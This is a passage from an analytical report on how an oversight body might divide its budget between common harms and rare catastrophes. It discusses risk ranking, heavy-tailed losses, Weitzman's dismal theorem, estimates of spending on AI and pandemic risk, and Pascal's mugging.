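Congress had reasons to keep that control. The agency's scientific advisers accepted that public views of risk include ideas about justice and fairness that estimates of deaths or damage leave out. A family living beside a waste site may care that someone else put it there, as well as how likely it is to make them ill.

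### What the EPA did next

According to GAO, the EPA began estimating how much risk each proposed change would add or remove while preparing its 1991 budget. During the 1990s it spent about $1 million a year helping states, cities and Native American tribes compare their environmental risks. By the end of the century there were 46 of these comparison projects.

Washington State's risk-ranking project was one of the most influential. Officials and advisers ranked 23 threats, and the state's ecology department moved $6.8 million from lower-risk problems to higher-risk ones. The legislature also passed new laws on clean air, water conservation and energy. In 1993 a new head reorganised the department and broke up the planning staff who had worked on the project. The officials who understood the rankings were gone within about five years of the project's start.

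Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill in 1991 that would have required the EPA to rank risks with expert advice and use the results to manage its resources. Congress did not pass it. In testimony to the Senate in 2000, the EPA described risk comparison as one consideration among many, alongside the law, costs, fairness and the concerns of local communities. It had reorganised its budget around its strategic goals, but said it would probably never set priorities mechanically from a ranking. It also still had trouble comparing long-term exposure to pollution with unlikely but severe chemical accidents. An oversight body faces the same problem when it compares common harms with catastrophes.

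The exercise clearly changed how officials discussed priorities. The evidence that it changed spending is much weaker and, apart from Washington's $6.8 million, consists mostly of new procedures.

### How many lives better spending could save

The best-known estimate of the loss from ignoring the rule comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues collected figures for 587 measures, from vaccinations to controls on toxic chemicals. Some saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost $99 billion for each year of life saved.

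Tengs and Graham then examined the 185 measures with national data. These cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, according to a summary Tengs wrote for the think tank NCPA. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million years of life, more than twice as many, which equals about 60,200 additional lives a year.

One of her examples is moving $45,000 a year from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants to screening black newborns for sickle cell disease. In the United States, the emission controls cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of black newborns were not getting it. The transfer would save about 192 years of life annually and make almost no difference to workers at the plants.

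Tengs also compared several rules for spending $210 million on ten measures:

| How to choose what to fund first | Years of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Existing spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years of life | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life saved | 9,325 |

Choosing measures by cost-effectiveness did best, but choosing those that affected the most people came within 4% of it. With only ten measures, a couple of large programmes can make the rules look more similar than they would be across a whole budget.

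Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found serious problems with the larger estimate. The 185 measures included 90 environmental controls, 79 of which the EPA had never put into effect. Tengs and Graham treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly or fully in use, so they were reallocating money that probably nobody was spending. They also counted some controls several times and left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature.

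Heinzerling also objected that they reduced future benefits by 5% for each year of delay. For a 35-year-old expected to live another 42 years, the last of those years counts as only about an eighth of a year. This makes measures against slow diseases such as cancer look much worse than measures that prevent immediate deaths.

Heinzerling was not a neutral critic, since she had opposed Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations. Her points about the data are specific and damaging, but they probably don't remove the whole gain. By her own account, only about 5% of the life-saving benefit came from controls on toxic substances, and more than half came from medicine. The figure of 60,200 lives is unreliable, but the cost per year of life varies so widely that better spending could probably have saved many people.

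A government body could not have achieved most of that gain, because the $21.4 billion included private spending, such as the money companies pay to control their own emissions. An environmental regulator can relax a rule for a factory, but it can't collect the savings and spend them on heart transplants. The marginal rule is most useful for money that one body controls.

### When nobody has measured the effect

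To use the rule, a body needs to know how much harm the next pound will prevent, which most evaluations don't measure. Bland and colleagues describe a simulation in which Australia's whole biosecurity system costs A$10 billion over 50 years and reduces expected damage from A$672 billion to A$347 billion, an average benefit of more than A$30 for each dollar. But another dollar might not prevent A$30 of damage, or even A$1. To find out, researchers would have to estimate the damage at several levels of spending, for each pest and each kind of work.

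An oversight body can sometimes run an experiment to measure how much extra spending reduces a common harm. For example, it could put extra fraud investigators in some regions and compare losses there with losses elsewhere. It can't do the same for biological attacks, because in most years no region will have one. It can test parts of the work, such as how quickly a laboratory identifies an unfamiliar pathogen, but it still needs judgement to estimate the reduction in expected losses from faster identification.

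That judgement can change spending on attacks by tens of millions of pounds. Suppose the body believes that each £1 million cuts the expected loss from attacks by 1%, and so spends £44 million on them. If the true figure is 0.2%, the mistake costs about £42 million compared with spending everything on fraud. If the body instead believes 0.2% and spends nothing on attacks, but the true figure is 1%, the mistake costs £66 million. If it considers the two figures equally likely, it should spend about £28 million on attacks. In this example, doubt about effectiveness is therefore a reason to spend less on catastrophes, but not to spend nothing. Doubt about the catastrophe's probability would also change the answer.

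Requiring measured results before funding anything would favour old programmes. Morgenstern noticed that managers of established EPA programmes could use years of monitoring data to justify more spending, while new programmes for emerging problems had no such data. An AI oversight body with thousands of fraud complaints and no recorded attacks would be similarly biased towards funding work on fraud, even if its staff had no preference for it.

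The simple rule also treats programmes as separate. A laboratory that reduces both harms should get credit for both, and projects large enough to alter the whole economy need a different calculation. Programmes can fail together, as Britain's two flu drugs did against Covid-19. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox shows that funding projects in order of priority can be a mistake when their uncertain benefits are linked in this way. A body trying to avoid the worst outcomes may do better with a slightly less effective project that would still work if the others failed.

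### When small programmes do nothing

The rule works best when every pound achieves something and each achieves a little less than the one before. Some programmes don't work like that. For example, a secure laboratory can't test dangerous pathogens until it has a building, equipment and trained staff, so an unfinished one is no use in an outbreak.

Suppose the body has to spend £30 million on a laboratory before work on attacks has any effect. After that, each £1 million cuts the expected loss from attacks by 1%, as before. With a £100 million budget, the last pound in each programme prevents the same loss when the body spends £46 million on fraud and £54 million on attacks, including the laboratory. But the body would do better not to build the laboratory, because that split leaves a total expected loss of £474 million, while spending the whole budget on fraud leaves £454 million.

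If the budget rises slightly, to about £110 million, building the laboratory becomes worthwhile, and the best amount to spend on attacks jumps from nothing to about £60 million. Spending only £10 million or £20 million on attacks is not sensible at any budget. A politician who offers a small sum for catastrophes as a compromise may therefore prevent less harm than by spending either nothing or about £60 million on them.

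A body can avoid this mistake by comparing whole programmes at a few realistic sizes. Bland and colleagues suggest valuing projects in blocks when there isn't enough data to estimate the effect of every extra pound. For the laboratory, the body might compare spending nothing, £60 million and £80 million, and calculate how much more fraud it would have to accept in each case. It should also check whether another agency has a laboratory that the body could pay to use, because sharing one could remove most of the £30 million starting cost and make a smaller programme worthwhile.

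## Arguments for giving rare catastrophes the larger share

Under the marginal rule, preventing catastrophes deserves more money only when the next pound does more good there. People who think it usually does give four main reasons. An agency's records tend to understate losses from rare events, preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal to people alive today, some losses are permanent, and these risks get so little money that the cheapest work may still be undone.

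### Why records usually understate heavy-tailed losses

Suppose a country suffers outbreaks of three sizes, which happen independently of one another:

| Outbreak | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 in 10 | £100m | £10m |
| Medium | 1 in 100 | £1bn | £10m |
| Large | 1 in 1,000 | £10bn | £10m |

The true expected loss is £30 million a year. An official who doesn't know these chances might simply average the losses in the agency's records. If many such countries kept records for the same number of years, the middle one would get these results:

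| Years of records | Average yearly loss in the middle record | Chance that a record's average is too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | £10m | 83% |
| 30 | £13m | 72% |
| 100 | £20m | 74% |
| 1,000 | about £29m | about 56% |

In ten years, the median country has one small outbreak and no large ones, so the average calculated from its records is a third of the true average. Even a century of records is usually too short, because nine in ten centuries contain no large outbreak.

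Most ten-year records understate the average annual loss, but in the few that include a large outbreak, losses average at least £1 billion a year, more than 30 times the true figure. An agency that budgets from its own recent losses will therefore spend too little most of the time and occasionally far too much.

Correcting the recorded average is difficult because it requires the probability of a large outbreak, and the record contains none. Even a century without one provides little evidence on whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from large outbreaks is £10 million a year at the higher risk and £1 million at the lower, so the official can be fairly sure that the average is too low without knowing how much to add.

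### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The most extreme argument from heavy tails comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under certain assumptions the expected harm from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit, however much data researchers collect. He called this the dismal theorem. It works roughly like this:

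1. An extra pound is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/*c*², where *c* is consumption, so halving consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable.
2. Future consumption is uncertain. Suppose its growth follows a bell curve, in which enormous falls are extremely unlikely.
3. Researchers don't know how wide the bell curve is. They have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow some chance that it is much wider than it looks.
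4. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a different curve, known as Student's *t*, with a much fatter tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data turns it back into a bell curve.
5. For larger and larger falls in consumption, the value of an extra pound now rises faster than the probability shrinks. When researchers multiply the two and add up the results, the total grows without limit.

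Suppose consumption falls to exp(−*y*) of its present level. An extra pound is then worth exp(2*y*) times its present value, while the probability of such a fall is roughly proportional to 1/*y*^*m*, where *m* is larger when there is more evidence. With *m* = 10, going from *y* = 10 to *y* = 20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but makes an extra pound about 485 million times more valuable. If researchers knew for certain that the bell curve had a standard deviation of 1, the same change would make the outcome about 10⁶⁵ times less likely, and they could safely ignore it.

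At *y* = 10, though, consumption has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its present level, and everyone would have starved long before that. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much a society would pay to avoid collapse. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if the society values survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if it values survival at 1,000 times. This makes the expected harm finite, but the result depends heavily on a minimum that nobody knows how to choose. He argues that ignoring the very worst cases doesn't help, because the answer then depends on where the analyst stops counting. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

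Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In the version without a minimum, zero consumption is infinitely bad. He notes that a society with those preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. No real society behaves like that. He thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad.

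The tail also has to be very fat. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus shows that expected harm is unlimited only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. He measures that aversion by the power of *c*, which was 2 in the first step above. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the periods. With a tail that fat, the power would have to be at least 4 for expected harm to be unlimited, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

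That evidence is useful for ordinary disasters but less convincing for the worst ones. Every country in the data could still trade with the rest of the world or receive help from it, and the period includes no worldwide collapse. Weitzman worried that the worst outcomes would be missing from the record. Dethier argues that the two economists disagree more about which possibilities a government should consider than about the evidence.

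Nordhaus's most useful objection for an oversight body is that the theorem leaves out policies. If asteroid impacts had unlimited expected harm but nobody could prevent the worst ones, those worst impacts wouldn't affect what a government should do. The theorem also doesn't help an oversight body choose between two catastrophes, because unlimited expected harm would justify spending the whole budget on each of them.

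He also suggests a practical test, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far from the fault people should build, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. If the safe distance stops changing, they can stop. If it keeps growing, the decision depends mainly on the events they know least about.

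Applying the test to the three outbreaks and counting only events with at least a 1-in-50 chance gives an expected loss of £10 million a year. Lowering the cutoff to 1 in 500 gives £20 million, and 1 in 5,000 gives £30 million. If a £100 billion outbreak with a 1-in-10,000 chance were also possible, including it would raise the figure to £40 million. When losses follow this pattern, the choice of cutoff matters more than any improvement in the data on small outbreaks.

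### What people alive today would pay

A government can also justify spending on catastrophes without unlimited harms or any concern for future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, counting only the benefits to people already alive. His rough formula is:

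share of income = effectiveness × risk × value of life

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 comes from dividing $10 million, the value of a statistical life, by average consumption of $56,000 a year.

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which the danger comes once, after ten years. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In the March 2025 draft, the best level of spending each year is:

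| Case | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% makes the best amount zero, and so does assuming that spending is five times less effective.

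Nobody has measured that effectiveness, so Jones had to assume it, and his wide range fairly reflects how little anyone knows. But the 33.1% depends on the ranges he chose, so the random runs can't show how likely zero is in reality.

The baseline result also fails a simple check. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

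The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model treats ten years as a single period and measures spending as a share of ten years' income. Before an adjustment for age, it values a life at 180 periods of consumption, but $10 million is worth 180 years of consumption, or 18 periods. With 18 in place of 180, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. The same correction reduces the rough formula's 1.8% to 0.18% a year over ten years.

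Even 0.18% of American GDP, about $50 billion a year, would be a huge oversight budget. So the correction removes the case for spending a sixth of national income, but it doesn't rule out much smaller programmes that work well. For example, a programme that cost each American $100 and cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each of them.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate that even if the risk from AI is around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But this estimate assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which no government can achieve, and a partial reduction would be worth less.

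### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley make a more practical estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, starting with a list of things governments could buy. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% a decade, which gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

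Their package for the US government would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Almost all of the $320 billion is for biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a $122 billion network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and another $10 billion is for reducing the risk of nuclear war.

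They assume that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then goes:

- American lives saved on average: about 181,500
- value at $7 million a life: $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Most of the other assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate, and they ignore foreign lives and smaller catastrophes. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate, together with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

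As with Jones, the result depends on effectiveness. To defend their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment helps explain the estimate but isn't evidence for it. Under their cautious assumptions, the package isn't worthwhile if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

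The two studies also make very different guesses about how much spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American. In Jones's baseline, that much spending would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since their package covers three dangers and includes vaccines and other familiar public health measures. But a budget based on either study would depend heavily on that study's guess.

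Shulman and Thornley's case for the biological measures is stronger, because they can base it on a disaster that has happened. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves even if they prevented no larger catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think this reduction in risk would be easy to achieve. That is a judgement, but governments can compare it with what testing and vaccines did against Covid-19.

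Critics have pointed out that an average can hide waste. If the whole package returns $1.60 for each dollar, some measures may return $5 and others 50 cents, and a government should fund only those that return more than they cost. Shulman and Thornley accept that a detailed analysis should look at each measure separately, though they expect all of them to pass a cost-benefit test under more realistic assumptions.

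Passing a cost-benefit test is also much easier than deserving the larger share of a fixed budget. Under the cautious assumptions, the package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. Many safety regulations cost far more per life, but the sickle cell screening that Tengs described cost $236 per year of life saved. An agency that must choose should fund programmes like that first while they are short of money. Shulman and Thornley make a good case that the United States should spend more on catastrophes in total, but that doesn't settle how to divide the money it already spends.

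Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for counting only ordinary costs and benefits. Some philosophers argue that preventing extinction matters above all because of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think that a government acting on this argument alone would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject such a policy.

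### Losses that cannot be undone

A society that values each pound more as it gets poorer suffers more from a rare large loss than from a certain small one with the same expected value. If harm follows the 1/*c*² rule from Weitzman's theorem, a society's wellbeing is proportional to −1/*c*. Each row below has the same expected loss, 1% of a year's consumption:

| Chance in a year | Consumption lost | Harm, compared with a certain 1% loss |
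| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 1.01 |
| 1 in 50 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 90 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 99 | 99% | 99 |

The difference is large only for losses that would nearly destroy a society. In a country that consumes £2 trillion a year, the £40 billion biological attack described earlier would cost 2% of a year's consumption. On this scale, a 1% chance of that attack is only about 2% worse than a certain loss of £400 million. An official who wants to give it much more weight needs a different reason, such as who would die in the attack or whether hospitals could cope.

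The total harm also depends on how long the loss lasts. The table assumes that consumption recovers after a year. If half of it disappeared for 50 years, the harm would be 50 times as large, before any discounting. Most catastrophes, however, would allow some recovery. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1%. The argument from permanent loss therefore applies fully to only about a fiftieth of the risk of nuclear war.

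Irreversible losses also make it valuable to keep options open. Suppose a developer wants to publish an AI model for anyone to download, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Publishing would bring £1 billion of benefits over several years, but the model has a 10% chance of helping people make biological weapons, which would cause £6 billion of harm. A year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would lose £100 million of the benefits.

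- Publish now: £1bn − 0.1 × £6bn = £400m
- Test first, and publish only if safe: 0.9 × £900m = £810m

Publishing the model immediately would do more good than harm on average, but waiting for the test results is worth £410 million more. Economists call this difference option value. It exists because the developer can use the results only if the model is still private.

The answer might change if the developer could withdraw the model. Suppose a year of public use would also reveal the danger, and a dangerous model would cause £600 million of harm before the developer withdrew it. Publishing now would then be worth 0.9 × £1 billion + 0.1 × (£100 million − £600 million) = £850 million, slightly more than testing first.

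Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), cited by Jones, show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Weitzman describes a similar problem with the climate. Because temperatures respond slowly to emissions, cutting emissions may no longer be enough to prevent a disaster by the time a society discovers it is heading for one.

For an oversight body, this argument mainly supports testing before irreversible decisions. It doesn't support every kind of spending on catastrophes. If the tests in the example could not identify a dangerous model, the developer would gain nothing from waiting and lose £100 million. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for instance if patients die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to discover.

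Many common harms, such as deaths from seasonal flu, are also irreversible for the people who suffer them. The worst catastrophes differ because they might destroy a society's ability to recover, and an oversight body should give them extra weight only to the extent that it has reason to expect this.

### Money for neglected risks

Growiec and Prettner report that spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research spending. They conclude that governments and companies are spending far too little. The usual reasoning is that when a field has received little funding, the most useful work is still left to do.

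A programme's small budget is a stronger reason to give it more money when returns fall quickly as spending grows. Suppose work on fraud gets £90 million, work on biological attacks gets £10 million, and each doubling of either budget prevents the same amount of additional harm. The next pound then does nine times as much good if it goes to work on biological attacks.

If the body receives an extra £80 million, it should spend all of it on attacks, which brings both programmes to £90 million. It should divide any further money equally. In this case, neglect is a reason to raise the smaller programme's budget to match the larger one's, but not to exceed it.

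Returns may also fall much more slowly than this. In the £100 million example, spending £44 million on attacks only reduced the value of the next £1 million from £4 million to £2.6 million, so the next pound would do about one and a half times as much good in an unfunded field as in a well-funded one.

Some fields have few people working in them because nobody knows what to do. If no test can reliably identify a dangerous model, a body that pays for more testing will achieve little, even if few people work on the problem. Some projects, like the secure laboratory described earlier, produce nothing below a minimum size. A shortage of specialists can also defeat the argument, since a new programme may hire them from another agency that was doing the same work.

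A risk can look neglected to one agency when others are working on it. For example, an AI oversight body may spend nothing on screening orders for synthetic DNA because the health department and the companies that make the DNA already pay for it. The body should count everyone's spending on a risk before it concludes that the cheapest work still needs to be done.

Neglect is a good reason to investigate a risk and run a few small trials, but it is weak evidence that the risk deserves a large permanent budget until someone has shown that the initial spending achieved something.

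### When averting every catastrophe costs too much

Martin and Pindyck warn against averting every catastrophe. In their example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date. Each would halve consumption, so together they would leave a quarter of it. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at that date.

They measure welfare with the same −1/*c* rule, without discounting, and add the results for today and the future date. If consumption today starts at 1, the three choices give:

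| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting just one of the two catastrophes is best, though averting both is better than doing nothing. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either one, which is more than the 35% it costs. But paying to avert one leaves society poorer, so any further sacrifice hurts more. It would then give up only about 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

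The amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe therefore can't be added up. Society would give up 60% of its consumption to avert both, not 80%. If economists separately found that a country should spend 15% of its income on AI risk, 15% on pandemics and 15% on nuclear war, it shouldn't conclude that it should spend 45% on all three.

The threat of one catastrophe also makes averting the other more valuable, because a society that expects to be poor has more reason to prevent a further loss. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% to avert the same catastrophe if the other also threatened.

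Martin and Pindyck also show that starting with the most serious catastrophe can be a mistake. In their example with three catastrophes, averting the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost, so society should choose that one if it can avert only one. But if it can avert any number of them, the best choice is to avert the other two and accept the first.

These results apply to projects large enough to change how rich a whole society is. Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for a project like a dam, provided there aren't too many such projects. If a country consumes £2 trillion a year, an oversight body with £100 million controls 0.005% of that consumption. Spending all of it would leave the country almost exactly as rich as before, so the body can use the marginal rule to divide its ordinary budget.

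## Arguments for giving common present harms the larger share

The case for spending more on catastrophes depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe and how much the spending would reduce that chance. Critics point out that officials usually have to guess both, and that different guesses can justify programmes of almost any size.

### Budgets based on guesses

Suppose a programme in the invented country would cost £40 million a year and halve the chance of a £40 billion biological attack. An official who thinks the chance is 0.1% a year will value the programme at £20 million a year and reject it. One who thinks it is 1% will value it at £200 million, and one who thinks it is 5% will value it at £1 billion. There are no past attacks to show who is right, so anyone who wants a bigger budget can argue for a higher probability.

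Forecasts made just after a disaster can be badly wrong. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. New York's mayor later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of similar attacks. Health officials have made similar mistakes, including with swine flu in 1976.

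Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, suggest a way to do the calculation without first guessing the probability. Their break-even method asks how often attacks would have to happen, if the programme didn't exist, for it to pay for itself:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

The FBI was spending about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. Mueller and Stewart generously assume that this removed 90% of the risk, and they put the total loss from an attack like 9/11 at $200 billion. The break-even rate is then 3 ÷ (200 × 0.9) = 0.017 attacks a year, or one every 60 years. Yearly American spending on domestic counter-terrorism had risen by $75 billion since 2001, and the table also applies the method to this increase, assuming that it removed half the risk.

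| Type of attack | Loss per attack | FBI's $3bn breaks even at | The extra $75bn breaks even at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500m | 6 or 7 a year | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5bn | 1 every 18 months | 30 a year |
| 9/11 | $200bn | 1 every 60 years | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5tn | 1 every 1,500 years | 1 every 33 years |

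Mueller and Stewart think some people could reasonably accept the FBI's budget on these figures, but they think the extra $75 billion was too much. They count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the twelve years after 9/11, with 19 people killed. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) similarly calculates that, at $15 million a life, $72 billion of spending would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year since 9/11.

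One objection is that few people died because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months just after 9/11, before most of the new security was in place. That is reasonable evidence against a large hidden wave of attacks, but much weaker evidence against a single very large attack, which might take years to plan.

Their conclusion also depends on the size of attack they assume. In their 2011 paper, the extra spending had to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing to be justified. That figure assumed a loss of $100 million per attack, as Nieman Watchdog explains. The 2014 paper uses $500 million for the same kind of attack, which by itself would cut the number to 333. At the other end of the table, a supporter of the $75 billion can argue that stopping one nuclear bombing every 33 years would justify the spending. The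 method still requires a guess, but makes it easier to argue about.

For the £40 million programme, the break-even chance is 0.2% a year, or one attack every 500 years. The officials who said 1% and 5% should both fund it, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The body can direct its research to their disagreement with the official who said 0.1%, which does affect it. If serious estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the body should admit that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

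Unreliable probabilities don't justify assuming that the risk is zero, since a low estimate is also a guess. Suppose the body thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be the true yearly chance. The average is about 0.5%, which is above the break-even point even though 0.01% is far below it.

Leaving probability out altogether is worse. Mueller and Stewart describe how the US Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets out of 80 for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A landmark that nobody would ever attack could score 80 + 0 = 80, while a less important target that was certain to be attacked might score only 50 + 20 = 70. Multiplying the two scores would have given the landmark zero.

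### Tiny chances of vast losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss can also give absurd answers when the stakes are enormous. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds money worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and he would give up only one, so it seems he should hand over the wallet. If he had named a smaller chance, the mugger could have promised more days.

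Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any guaranteed benefit, a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one is worth more. An oversight body that accepted this view could end up abandoning fraud victims to guard against a very unlikely disaster, if the disaster was described as large enough.

Rejecting fanaticism is difficult. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That looks like an excellent trade. He then repeats the offer again and again, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance by 0.999.

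| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks better than stopping, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to do one of these things:

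- accept that a tiny chance of a vast gain can beat any certain gain, which they call recklessness
- refuse some trade in which the chance falls slightly and the prize could be as large as you like, which they call timidity
- deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C

Most people want to keep the principle in the last line, which leaves a choice between recklessness and timidity.

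Timidity also has strange results, though it looks sensible at first. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer can make such a change 1,000 times in all, each time multiplying the usual number of lives saved by ten and reducing the number saved in the bad case by one. The machine then has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can rank the original machine above this one, but only by rejecting at least one of the improvements.

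Reckless theories have trouble with a gamble that yields 2 units of value with a chance of 1/2, 4 units with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person would therefore trade any prize they won for another try, even though they know the next prize will also be finite.

### Ignoring small probabilities

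Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the stakes. That deals with the mugger, but someone has to decide what counts as very small. Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, lists some suggestions:

| Who suggested it | Ignore chances below |
| --- | --- |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 |
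| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon set his cut-off at the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Monton thinks the cut-off can differ from person to person, within reason.

The result of applying the simplest version of the rule depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening this year, the chance that it happens in any particular hour is about 1 in 876,000. That is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, so an official could ignore every hour of the year and conclude that there was no risk. Under the rule, a free lottery ticket is also worth nothing, although its holder might win and can't lose anything.

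A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at the extreme ends. This solves the problem with the hours. But Kosonen points out that a series of choices can lead someone who follows it to pay for something they could have kept for free. Beckstead and Thomas add that tail discounting makes a chance just above the cut-off vastly more important than one just below it.

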